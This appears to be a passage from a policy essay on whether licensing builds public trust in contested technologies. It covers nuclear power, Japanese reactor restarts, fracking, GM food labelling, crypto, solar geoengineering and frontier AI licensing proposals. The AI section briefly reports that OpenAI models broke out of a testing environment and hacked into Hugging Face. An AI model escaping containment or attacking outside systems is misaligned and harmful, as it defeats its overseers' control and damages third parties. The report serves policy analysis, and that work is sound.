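American utilities ordered 231 reactors up to 1974, 15 more after that, and none after 1977. The decline in orders was therefore well under way before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Utilities also cancelled 134 reactors between 1970 and 1989.

*The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) argues that sudden reversals like this are a normal part of American politics. When the public is enthusiastic about a new technology, its supporters can set up institutions that favour it. These institutions may last for decades, then collapse quickly when people come to see the technology differently and opponents find other officials who will listen.

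Nuclear power fits this description well. For years, one congressional committee had exclusive jurisdiction over nuclear bills and exclusive access to much of the relevant information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. By the time Congress abolished the committee in 1977, more than a dozen committees had some say.

Baumgartner and Jones traced such changes by coding The New York Times, congressional records and the Readers' Guide, an index of magazine articles. Their data on media coverage show which image of a technology dominated at a given time. *Studying Policy Dynamics*, by Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, explains that congressional hearings, like the magazine index, served as a measure of public attention. If the theory is right, hostile coverage and hearings before new committees should come before a change in policy. *Nuclear Energy*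 (2006), a working paper, applied the theory to Britain and found some support for it.

This method can establish the order of events, but it can't easily separate the effect of bad publicity from the effects of rising construction costs and weakening demand for electricity, which alone would have led utilities to cancel some plants. Baumgartner and Jones's theory also suggests that early licensing protected the industry in a way critics don't usually describe, by keeping the important decisions among people who already favoured nuclear power, so that nobody else had to be won over.

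Cohen and Lichter reported in *Nuclear Power* (1983) that most scientific experts still strongly supported nuclear energy even as public opposition grew. Whatever effect licensing had on the experts' support, that support did not carry over to the public.

In a law signed in October 1974, Congress gave the AEC's licensing work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research and development to another agency. Both began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The AEC had already tried to change its approach in 1971, when its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry to stop expecting the agency to fight its battles and said it would act as a "referee serving the public interest". Many environmentalists were pleased, but the disputes continued.

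Lawsuits multiplied after the dual role ended, and by 1978, 45 percent of Americans opposed building a nuclear plant near their homes, well up from five years earlier. This suggests that the dual role was not the main reason for public distrust. But three years is a short time to rebuild trust, and the split may have stopped opinion from getting even worse. The accident at Three Mile Island then gave people a new reason for doubt.

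### Japan after Fukushima

Japan also took licensing away from officials who promoted the technology. Before 2011 its nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry responsible for developing nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Support for nuclear energy fell from 62 percent before the disaster to 39 percent the following month, and all the country's plants eventually shut down. In 2012 the government set up a more independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority.

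The new regulator is slow and sometimes refuses approval. The owner of the Tomari 3 reactor applied to restart it in July 2013 and waited until July 2025 for approval, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. In 2024 the regulator found that the Tsuruga 2 reactor failed its standards because an active fault ran underneath. The first restart under the new rules came in 2015. Asia Economy reported that 14 reactors were in commercial operation by December 2025, compared with 54 before the disaster. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant on 21 January 2026, according to Adnkronos' *2026 POLLS* (2026). The plant had been idle for almost 14 years.

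The newspapers Nikkei and Asahi and the news agency Jiji have all polled people on whether reactors should restart. Their questions and methods differ, so the fairest comparison is between polls by the same organisation.

| Pollster | Date | For restarts | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei | September 2021 | 44% | – |
| Nikkei | March 2022 | 53% | 38% |
| Jiji | July 2022 | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Jiji | December 2025 | 44.7% | 26.1% |
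| Asahi | February 2023 | 51% | 42% |
| Asahi | February 2026 | 51% | 35% |

Approval by the new regulator poorly explains the rise in support, and energy prices fit the timing much better. Reactors had been restarting since 2015, but Asahi's annual survey did not find a majority in favour until 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* (2023). The nine-point jump in the Nikkei poll took only six months. During that time Russia invaded Ukraine, power prices surged and Tokyo received warnings of electricity shortages, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Most Japanese back nuclear power for first time since Fukushima* (2022).

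Support then stopped growing, although restarts continued. It fell slightly between the two polls in Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) and was the same in both Asahi polls. Opposition in the Asahi polls fell by seven points, while the share who took neither side roughly doubled. Some former opponents may have got used to the reactors without coming to approve of them. If so, the restarts helped to normalise nuclear power without making it more legitimate.

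The regulator may still have mattered, because Nikkei asked whether reactors should restart "if safety can be ensured". High prices gave people a reason to want the reactors back, but some might have opposed a restart under the old regulator. NAMPA's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), a news agency report on the latest Asahi poll, mentions stricter safety rules as well as energy prices. A survey that asked the same people about their bills and their trust in the regulator could help separate the two influences.

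Public acceptance of existing reactors did not extend to building more. In August 2022, 58 percent of people polled by Asahi opposed new or expanded plants and 34 percent were in favour, as Jeong reports in *Japanese Government's 'Consideration of New and Expanded Nuclear Power Plants'*.

National polls also reveal little about the views of people who live near a reactor. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is in Niigata prefecture, but it belongs to the utility that supplies Tokyo. When Niigata's assembly backed the restart in December 2025, more than 300 people protested outside. A 77-year-old protester told reporters that "if something was to happen at the plant", local people "would be the ones to suffer the consequences" (The Star's *Clear path for nuclear comeback* (2025)).

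### Shale gas in England

Companies extract shale gas by fracking, or pumping fluid underground at high pressure to crack the rock. The British government strongly supported the industry, and in 2016 it overruled Lancashire County Council to let the company Cuadrilla drill near Blackpool. Fracking began there in October 2018. By then the government's tracking survey had found more opponents than supporters for several years, and opposition kept growing. In August 2019 the work set off an earthquake that people felt across the area, and that November the government halted fracking in England.

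The earthquakes probably explain some of the later opposition, but opponents already outnumbered supporters before Cuadrilla started, when the industry had official backing and had done very little fracking. Overruling the council may have added to the opposition, because it showed local people that they would have to put up with the disturbance whether they agreed or not.

### Genetically modified food on two continents

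The rules for recombinant DNA helped scientists resume laboratory work, but they did not settle whether people would eat food made with the technology. In 1986 the American government decided that existing agencies could regulate genetically modified (GM) products under existing laws. Officials assumed that such products were not dangerous in themselves, then looked at the evidence on each one. The European Union wrote special laws for GM organisms, which allow officials to withhold approval because harm is possible, even if nobody has shown that it is likely. A product that passes the EU's scientific assessment still needs a political decision. Some companies complained that they would have preferred an outright moratorium, because they would at least have known to invest elsewhere.

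European regulators approved several GM products in the 1990s. Public support still fell in the second half of the decade, according to the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. The EU approved no new GM products from 1998 to 2004. Many people had recently learned that British officials were wrong to say beef was safe during the BSE ("mad cow disease") epidemic. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but the episode gave them good reason to doubt the next official assurance about food. The early GM crops also offered shoppers very little. Most resisted insects or weedkillers, which mainly benefited farmers and seed companies.

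Approval gave the companies a very large market in the United States without making the technology popular. Americans have eaten GM food for decades, but most American consumers said they opposed the use of the technology in food, and opposition had been rising for a decade, according to the University of Vermont's *Mandatory labels reduce GMO food fears*. Many were presumably eating GM food without knowing, because no national law required a label.

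### What happened when Vermont required labels

Many scientific organisations opposed compulsory labels on genetically modified food because they feared that shoppers would read them as warnings. The economist Jayson Lusk admits in *GMO labels* to having expected the same. In July 2016 Vermont became the only American state to put a compulsory labelling law into effect. The law required packages to carry a short statement that the food was produced, or partly produced, with genetic engineering.

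Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared the change in attitudes to GM food in Vermont with the change elsewhere in the United States. They used 7,871 responses from three rounds of surveys before the labels appeared and two afterwards. Vermonters said by telephone how far they supported or opposed GM food, while other Americans said online how concerned they were that it was a health hazard. Both questions used a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most negative.

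| Survey | Vermont: average opposition | Rest of the US: average concern |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| *Labels appear, July 2016* | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Vermont's average fell from 3.85 before the labels to 3.62 after them, a drop of 0.24 using unrounded figures, while the average elsewhere rose by 0.04. If Vermont would otherwise have followed the rest of the country, the simplest estimate is that the labels lowered opposition by 0.28 points. Vermont and the rest of the country were asked different questions, but this matters less because each answered the same question throughout and the estimate compares only the changes. The difference would matter if events could change people's concern about their health without changing their support for the technology, or the reverse.

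Kolodinsky and Lusk's main estimate is larger, a fall in opposition of 0.59 points, or 19 percent. It allows for different trends in Vermont and the rest of the country before the labels. Opposition in Vermont had been rising, so the fall is measured against an assumed further rise, which makes it larger. The 19 percent is a share of the average score after the labels. As a share of the score the model predicts without them, the same fall is about 16 percent. Both percentages measure the change in the average score, not the share of opponents who changed their minds.

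The direction of the result is more convincing than its size. All five versions of the analysis showed a fall in opposition, including one that left out neighbouring states where shoppers might have seen the labels. But Vermont is only one state, and March 2016 was an unusually hostile month there. By March 2017 opposition was almost back to its level of March 2014, so perhaps opinion had returned to normal after a bad year. Or the labels may have reassured people for as long as they noticed them. A federal law overrode Vermont's within four weeks, and some labels then gradually disappeared.

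The study is good evidence that a plain label need not frighten people, but weaker evidence that it reassures them. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give shoppers a sense of control, though they did not measure this. GM food was legal in Vermont before and after labelling began, so if the labels did reduce opposition, telling people what they were buying achieved something that official permission had not.

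England has since taken a different approach. A 2023 law exempts gene-edited plants from the stricter GM rules if traditional breeding could have produced the same changes, and it does not require labels on the resulting food. This makes sense if the plants are no riskier than ordinary ones. But if having a choice reassured people in Vermont, shoppers in England may lose some trust in the technology when they find out they have been eating unlabelled gene-edited food.

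### Cultivated meat

Approval can also prompt opponents to act. In June 2023, after reviewing its safety, federal regulators cleared the first two American producers to sell cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells without slaughtering an animal. Florida and Alabama banned its sale in 2024, and other states followed.

Nothing was on sale to ban before the federal decision, so clearance probably made the dispute start sooner. Finding the meat safe could do little to win over the bans' supporters, because many of them wanted to protect ranchers and traditional farming. The bans are weak evidence about public opinion, though. Legislators passed them, often with the support of cattle farmers who had a business reason to keep out a competitor, and very few Americans had ever tasted the product.

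### Why approval did not reassure people

*Socio-psychological determinants of public acceptance of technologies* (Gupta, Fischer and Frewer, 2012) reviewed 292 papers, mostly from Europe and North America, on ten controversial technologies. Researchers examined perceived risk most often (86 times), followed by trust (63) and perceived benefit (51). These counts show what researchers studied, which may differ from what matters most to the public. Still, trust and perceived benefit help to explain much of what happened to nuclear power and GM food.

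In their model of approval, Carpenter and colleagues assume that people believe the regulator's test results. By 1971 many Americans no longer believed the Atomic Energy Commission. After a debate between a critic and a radiation expert from a government laboratory, one student said, "Dr. Bond sounds good, but we can't believe him. He works for the government." Another licence does not reassure someone who thinks this way, and a stricter safety limit may look to them like an admission that the old one was dangerous.

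An agency that both licenses and promotes a technology invites this distrust, and the clearest example is the Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy about its cooling tests. But the United States and Japan both separated the two roles, and neither saw support recover quickly. Keeping the roles separate from the start is probably much easier than regaining people's trust after combining them. A separate regulator would still not be enough by itself, because people can distrust it for reasons unrelated to its conduct, as Europeans did after BSE.

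Whether people can refuse the risk also seems to matter. Families living beside a reactor or a fracking site cannot refuse it, and a licence may add to their grievance because it lets a company expose them to it. The Vermont labels on genetically modified food come closest to testing this, since they gave people a way to refuse the food without changing the food itself. The study did not measure people's sense of control, so the idea is plausible but unproven.

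There is stronger evidence that benefits affect public acceptance. Japanese support for restarting reactors rose when electricity became expensive, years after the new regulator had started approving them. Neither British shale gas nor the first GM crops produced a benefit that households could see. IVF, by contrast, had given many couples children before Parliament licensed it.

All of these cases stayed controversial, so they are not a fair sample. A proper test would also include technologies that people came to accept even though they distrusted the regulator or had the risk imposed on them. Distrust and imposed risk also seem to predict public opinion better than they predict what companies or governments do. French reactors and American GM crops both spread widely while much of the public disapproved of them.

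## Arguments for leaving a technology unlicensed: crypto-assets and solar geoengineering

Some critics have urged governments not to regulate a contested activity at all, because they thought even sensible rules would make it respectable. Economists made this argument about crypto-assets, digital tokens such as bitcoin that people mostly buy hoping the price will rise. Scholars of environmental politics have made a similar argument about solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away, for example with fine particles released high in the atmosphere.

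### The case for letting crypto burn

FTX, one of the world's largest crypto exchanges, collapsed in November 2022, and its customers could not withdraw their money. Many politicians wanted new rules. The economists Schoenholtz and Cecchetti (2022) argued in *Let Crypto Burn* that it was "far better to do nothing". They thought regulation would give crypto "undeserved legitimacy" and lead to calls for public bailouts the next time it crashed.

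*Let Crypto Burn* (2022), a post on the Money and Banking blog, argues that giving crypto legitimacy would also give the government responsibility for it. The online game World of Warcraft has more than 120 million players and its own economy, but no financial regulator oversees it, so players who lose money don't expect the government to help. Crypto investors might expect help if a regulator supervised the market. The post also argues that light rules would tempt financial firms to move ordinary business into crypto, where they would face fewer restrictions. Banks would be more willing to buy crypto and accept it as security for loans. The 2022 crash did not threaten the wider financial system, but a later one might if banks had lent against crypto.

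Schoenholtz and Cecchetti still wanted the law to restrict crypto. Prosecutors would pursue fraud under existing laws, and the government would forbid banks, brokers, insurers and pension funds to own crypto or give customers access to it. Without links to the real economy, crypto trading "might as well be occurring on Mars". Their plan to do nothing therefore depended on a strict ban, because without it banks could have built up the links that Schoenholtz and Cecchetti feared, even with no official approval.

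Others doubted that crypto would go away. Hyun Song Shin, head of research at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, questioned this in the Financial Times' *The great crypto crisis is upon us*. He agreed that crypto had needed exchanges and similar firms to bring in money from the public, but thought policy had to deal with that dependence. Senator Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate banking committee, called for more regulation and did not rule out a ban, but he acknowledged that one would be very difficult because crypto "will go offshore" (Fortune, 2022).

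### Finance or gambling

The House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted Britain to regulate crypto as gambling. According to SCL's *House of Commons Treasury Committee issues report on cryptoassets*, the committee was mainly concerned with "unbacked" tokens such as bitcoin, which have no other asset behind them and which it thought served "no useful social purpose". The "halo" it feared included consumers thinking crypto was safer than it was and wrongly believing that the law protected them.

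Gambling companies need licences too, so the committee was objecting to a particular kind of licence. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti also liked the gambling label, because it would signal that crypto was unfit for serious financial use. If they are right, a government can permit and supervise an activity without recommending it, as long as it picks the right category. The signal might not have been strong, though, since many people in Britain regard gambling as an ordinary pastime.

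The government replied, in the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Regulating Crypto* (2023), that the market was already harming consumers. Early findings suggested that FTX had mixed customers' money with its own and failed to manage conflicts of interest with its trading arm. Ministers thought gambling rules alone would do little about such problems. British consumers could already use foreign exchanges, and rules unlike those of other countries might drive more of the trade abroad. Ministers accepted that a halo effect was possible, but expected clear information about the risks to reduce it.

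### How prices responded to regulation

If official recognition helps crypto, its price should rise when governments announce rules for it. In *Regulating cryptocurrencies*, a study for the BIS, Auer and Claessens (2018) tested this with 151 events that Reuters reported between the start of 2015 and June 2018. Over 24 hours, the price of bitcoin rose by an average of 1.52 percent around favourable news and fell by an average of 3.12 percent around unfavourable news.

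| Type of news | What happened to the price of bitcoin |
|---|---|
| A ban | Fell sharply |
| Treating crypto as a security, like a share | Fell |
| Stricter rules against money laundering, or for exchanges | Fell by about 4 percentage points over ten days (median) |
| Decisions on links with banks and regulated markets | Fell by about 6.4 points on average |
| A legal framework designed for crypto | Rose |
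| General warnings to the public | No statistically significant change |

Crypto's price rose after news of a dedicated framework, which fits Schoenholtz and Cecchetti's argument. But the price fell after news of its treatment as a security, which would also have given it a recognised place in finance. Auer and Claessens think investors wanted a clear legal status with light rules, and expected a dedicated framework to be milder than securities law. The price may therefore have risen because investors expected lenient terms, with respectability adding little.

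The results also suggest that disapproval has little effect unless officials act on it. Bans and restrictions lowered prices. Regulatory news also affected the number of active bitcoin addresses, a rough measure of users. Auer and Claessens attribute these effects to the industry's reliance on banks and other regulated firms to turn ordinary money into crypto. Traders could still get around national rules. When China hinted at strict regulation in January 2017, much of the trading moved into other Asian currencies.

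Prices measure what investors expect to earn, so they cannot show whether the public came to see crypto as safe or proper. They also often began to move several hours before Reuters published the news, which makes it harder to time an announcement's effect.

### Whether regulation misleads buyers

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has since tested this halo effect directly. For *Cryptoasset Regulation and Consumer Decision-Making* (2025), Belton, Sheth and colleagues asked 10,817 people to divide an imaginary £1,000 between bitcoin, three other investments and cash. They told a randomly chosen group that the FCA did not regulate crypto the way it regulates most products, and told the rest that it did. Some of the rest also read which protections they would and would not have.

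People who thought crypto was unregulated put an average of £137 into bitcoin. Those who thought it was regulated put in £12 to £18 more, or roughly 9 to 13 percent. The extra money seems to have come from other investments rather than cash, although the falls in those investments were not statistically significant.

Some of this increase could be reasonable, because regulation in the experiment brought real benefits, such as a duty to keep customers' assets separate from the firm's own. But people who learned only that crypto was regulated also became more likely to believe in protections they did not have. The share who knew that the national compensation scheme would not cover them fell by about 4 percentage points from 43 percent, and the share who knew they could not take a mis-selling complaint to the financial ombudsman fell by about 6 points from 32 percent. They seem to have assumed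 that a regulated product came with the usual protections.

Explaining the rules helped less than ministers had hoped. Fewer than half of the people who had just read that the compensation scheme did not cover crypto answered correctly when asked whether it did. The explanation also did not significantly reduce the extra investment. This is good evidence for a modest halo effect, though people may be more careful with their own money than with an imaginary £1,000.

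The experiment also suggested that regulating crypto may reduce trust in the regulator. Among people who had heard of the FCA, 26 percent of those who thought crypto was unregulated reported high trust in the regulator, compared with 23 percent of those who learned that the FCA regulated crypto but not what that meant. Belton and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of explanation. Some people may also have thought less of the FCA for taking on a product they distrusted.

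### What happened to crypto

Crypto did not collapse. The price of bitcoin more than doubled in 2023. American regulators did not approve the first funds that held it directly until January 2024, but hopes of that approval contributed to the rise.

British ownership also grew before the country had a full licensing regime. According to the FCA's *Cryptoassets consumer research 2025 (Wave 6)* (2025), 12 percent of adults owned crypto in 2024, about three times the share in 2021. Fedorova, in *FCA warns on UK crypto use increase despite gaps in understanding*, reports an early change in attitudes. The share of people who considered crypto a gamble fell from 47 to 38 percent in a single year, while the number of owners rose from 1.9 million to 2.3 million. Crypto became more normal without a licence, though Britain gave it some recognition by requiring firms to register under money-laundering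 rules from 2020 and introducing advertising rules in October 2023.

Ownership then fell to 8 percent by August 2025, while the government was preparing the new regime, so the prospect of regulation evidently did not cause a rush to buy. Past and present buyers had also become more realistic about the risks, with 66 percent saying they had expected no protection if something went wrong, up from 59 percent a year earlier. These figures cannot establish what effect licensing will have, because the full regime had not yet begun.

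In the same survey, only 9 percent of non-users said that more regulation would make them more likely to invest, but another 20 percent said it would if it included some financial protection against a firm's failure. In its experiment, the FCA assumed that the compensation scheme would not cover crypto. If it doesn't, the 20 percent can be expected to stay away, unless they mistakenly assume that regulation includes compensation.

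The European Union went further and adopted a law called MiCA in 2023. By early 2025 the law required firms that provide crypto services to get a licence, with a transition period for existing firms. Within months ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, told licensed firms not to confuse customers about which products the law covered (*Avoiding Misperceptions*, 2025). A firm's licence could give customers "potentially misguided reassurance" about its unregulated products too, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA public statement* (2025) puts it. This is a regulator's judgement rather than a measurement, but it closely matches what the British experiment found.

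MiCA also closed part of the market. Consob's *Crypto-assets* (2026) reports that firms without a licence by 1 July 2026 had to stop taking new clients and wind down, and that these firms might include major providers. Consumer interest was rising at the time, which European supervisors attributed partly to aggressive promotion on social media (EBA, *EU Supervisory Authorities warn consumers of risks and limited protection*). A rise in ownership after MiCA would therefore be weak evidence of a halo effect from licensing.

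The US Congress passed the GENIUS Act in July 2025. It allows approved companies to issue stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Its main provisions take effect by January 2027, so it is too early to judge whether they have changed how Americans see crypto.

### The call for a ban on solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering has no customers to protect, and nobody has used it on a large scale. In *Solar geoengineering* (2022), Biermann, Oomen and colleagues called on governments to agree never to use it. They objected to its "normalization" as a possible climate policy, and thought even rules for research could contribute to that normalization.

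Biermann and colleagues start from the difficulty of governing solar geoengineering fairly. Someone would have to decide how much to cool the planet, by what method and for how long, and each choice would affect countries differently. They think a fair system would give the most vulnerable countries a collective veto. They doubt that powerful countries would accept one, and no existing international body could enforce it.

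If nobody can govern the use of a technology fairly, rules for developing it may mislead people into thinking that somebody can. Biermann and colleagues warn that voluntary codes of conduct and discussions among interested groups risk "premature legitimization". They also fear that energy companies and oil-producing countries would use the prospect of a cheap remedy to justify delaying emissions cuts. Legal Planet's *Should There Be a 'Non-Use' Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?* (2023) supports this with the history of carbon removal, where exaggerated promises have helped commercial interests resist phasing out fossil fuels.

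Countries that signed the agreement would refuse to fund the development of solar geoengineering, ban outdoor experiments and grant no patents on it. They would also promise not to use the technology if others developed it, and would oppose treating it as a policy option in international bodies, including the UN's scientific panel on climate change. General climate research could continue. The agreement would ban the technology rather than leave it without rules.

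Biermann and colleagues think the agreement could work even if many countries stayed out, because it would discourage foundations, companies and universities from taking part in solar geoengineering. They assume official disapproval would make the work less respectable and so harder to fund, just as critics of licensing fear that official approval would make a technology more respectable.

Supporters of research reply that the world will probably miss its temperature targets and should find out whether solar geoengineering could help. A committee of the US National Academies recommended a research programme in 2021, along with rules to make the work public and restrict outdoor releases. Supporters see such rules as a way to keep research small and open to criticism. The disagreement is largely about what would happen without rules. They help research continue if it would otherwise stop, but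 they may be the only way to limit research that would otherwise go on in private.

### What happened to outdoor experiments

Public opposition has stopped several open experiments without any international agreement. In 2021, Harvard researchers halted a planned equipment test for a balloon experiment over Sweden after Indigenous people and environmentalists objected. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024. That year, the city of Alameda, California, stopped University of Washington researchers who were spraying sea-salt particles from a retired aircraft carrier to study how to brighten clouds.

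Meanwhile, the start-up Make Sunsets had released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments, and the company continued them in the United States. Its releases were far too small to affect the climate, but they are awkward for opponents of research, because the scientists who announced their plans were easier to stop than a company that hadn't.

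Solar geoengineering has also remained reputable enough to attract funding, despite the call for a non-use agreement and the opposition to earlier tests. In 2025 a British government agency announced funding for a programme that included small outdoor experiments, with public consultation beforehand. The same year Stardust, a private company developing reflective particles, raised $60 million from investors.

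There is less evidence for the fear that geoengineering will weaken support for cutting emissions, at least among the public. In an experiment by Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), Germans who learned about the technology bought more carbon offsets than those who did not, perhaps because the idea of altering the atmosphere made climate change seem more serious. But Biermann and colleagues worry mainly about governments and energy companies, which have much more to gain from delaying cuts than someone buying an offset. Experiments on individuals cannot show how governments and companies would behave.

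### When withholding recognition can work

Refusing to recognise an activity is most likely to hold it back when it depends on something the objectors control. Outdoor geoengineering experiments need a site and usually public or charitable money, and the scientists who run them have reputations to protect. Local opponents could therefore stop a test by making it embarrassing. Crypto had millions of paying customers and exchanges in many countries, so a government that disapproved of it but left it legal had little influence over it. Cutting its links with banks would have been more effective, but that would have required regulation.

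Others can also provide the support that a government withholds, as private donors did for some American stem-cell research and private investors could do for geoengineering.

Waiting to regulate also carries different risks for the two technologies. According to Belton and colleagues, reports to the FCA of crypto scams and fraud rose from about 3,000 in 2020 to about 9,000 in 2022, while Britain debated how to regulate crypto. Existing buyers had very little protection without a licensing regime, although a licence might have misled some buyers about how well they were protected. Nobody yet relies on solar geoengineering in this way, so governments can refuse to support it without abandoning any users.

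That may not last, because some methods could be cheap enough for a few countries to use alone, as Biermann and colleagues acknowledge. A government facing deadly heat would have a much stronger reason to ignore international disapproval than a university deciding whether to launch a balloon.

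## Proposals and practice in licensing frontier AI

Like crypto, frontier AI already has many users, but few companies can afford to build it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed licensing proposal based on American aircraft certification, put the cost of training one of the most capable models at over $100 million and projected that it would reach $1 billion by 2027. A regulator would therefore have only a handful of applicants.

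As of December 2026, no American law requires a developer to get permission before training a model. But the federal government has forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay a release. Members of Congress have introduced bills that range from yearly registration to a permanent ban.

### What a government could license

To train a model, a developer feeds it vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Under a training licence, the developer would need permission before starting. Officials would have to judge the developer's plan, because there would not yet be a model to test.

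A release licence comes later, when officials can test the finished model. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill from 2025, is close to this approach. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy advanced AI systems unless they complied with the programme. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

A release licence alone would not cover a company's own use of a model between training and release, for instance to write software or do research. Models can evidently do harm before any customer uses them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

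Governments could also control the large computing facilities that developers need for training. A regulator that knows who is renting these facilities is more likely to catch someone who trains without a licence. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much blunter control, a bill that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026).

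### The early designs

In the influential early paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that frontier models can develop dangerous abilities that nobody expects or notices, that misuse is hard to prevent after release, and that models can spread quickly. The 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

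"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report on their work, and make sure that developers met the standards. It suggested licensing as one way to ensure compliance. The proposal was to license "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier AI, which was more tentative about development. The paper also warned that too much regulation could stifle innovation.

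*Certified Safe* proposes a procedure for licensing frontier AI. A company that plans to train a model above a set size first applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how the model's abilities will grow during training. The regulator verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.

While the regulator monitors the training, it lists the requirements the model must meet before release, and the company plans experiments to test each one. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets out how the company may release the model and what safety measures it must keep up afterwards.

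The first of these decisions differs from the approvals that Carpenter and colleagues modelled, because the regulator has no test results yet and has to rely on forecasts. The proposal partly makes up for this with tests at intervals during training. If a model improved much faster than the company had forecast, the regulator would have reason to doubt that the company understood what it was building.

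The later decision depends on tests that may not exist. An aircraft regulator can specify how much load a wing must bear, but nobody has a complete list of what makes an AI model ready for release. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this and the difficulty of designing a reliable experiment for each requirement. It also warns that a company might bypass the process by using an unapproved model internally. Its most urgent recommendations are therefore to improve testing, define readiness for release and find better ways to detect large training runs.

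ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is a shorter and stricter plan from a group that campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. It would turn national AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to study the technology, into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence:

- **A training licence** for developers whose models will exceed a set amount of computation. Applicants must explain how they will reduce the risks and how they would shut down a system that became too dangerous.
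- **A compute licence** for large data centres and cloud providers, which must track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- **An application licence** for developers who build on a licensed model. Approval is automatic unless they significantly increase the model's abilities.

Some things would stay forbidden under any licence, much as the HFEA cannot license research on an embryo beyond 14 days. AI systems would not be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, for example, or to improve other AI systems. These bans would also apply to models too small to need a training licence. If a developer broke the bans, the regulator could revoke its licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges.

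Renewal is the least developed part of these plans. *Certified Safe* proposes an authorisation that covers one planned model, so the company would have to apply again for the next. ControlAI gives none of its licences an expiry date. A regulator could copy British embryo research, where a licence covers a single project for a limited time. This approach would be harder to apply to AI if developers kept retraining an existing model instead of starting a new one, because someone would have to decide when it had become a different project.

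### How computation thresholds work

Before training a model, a developer has to know whether the training requires a licence. Proposals therefore tend to base the requirement on how much computation the training will take, counted in arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications.

Developers can estimate in advance how many operations it will take to train a model. A common approximation is six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations. ControlAI sets its threshold at 10²⁵, so the developer would need a licence. But the model would fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ in the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026.

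The higher of these thresholds is ten times the lower. *Certified Safe* reports that the computation used in training had been growing more than fourfold a year since 2017. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months.

The FRONTIER Act also counts the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains the model further by rewarding good results. If the developer in the example used another 8 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the bill would cover the model. Without this rule, a developer could stay below the threshold by doing more of the training in the later stages.

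ControlAI's threshold for data centres is based on speed instead, at 10¹⁷ operations per second. Running constantly at full speed, a facility at the threshold would need 100 million seconds, or just over three years, to perform 10²⁵ operations. A developer wanting to finish in 100 days would need about twelve such facilities. The compute licence would therefore cover even facilities much too small to train a frontier model quickly on their own, which makes it harder to avoid the rules by splitting the work between several sites.

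The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Anderljung and colleagues suggested it as a first filter and pointed out that better data and new methods can also produce a highly capable model. A fixed threshold may therefore miss a dangerous model that took little computation to train. It may also catch harmless models, as *Certified Safe* warns. Testing what a model can do is more direct, but developers can't run the tests until they have a model to test, so tests are better suited to deciding whether a model may be released than to deciding who may begin training.

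### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

The American government's first moves in 2026 dealt with the release of AI models. In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities, and on 2 June President Trump signed an executive order in response. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the order's two main parts. Officials would develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and use them to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". They would also design a voluntary framework under which developers gave the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".

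The developer and the government would choose these partners together. This narrower release would take the place of an immediate public launch, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency had 60 days to decide how to identify the models, according to an EY client briefing.

The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) said this clause confirmed that the administration preferred to cooperate with the industry. EY thought compulsory preclearance would probably need a law from Congress.

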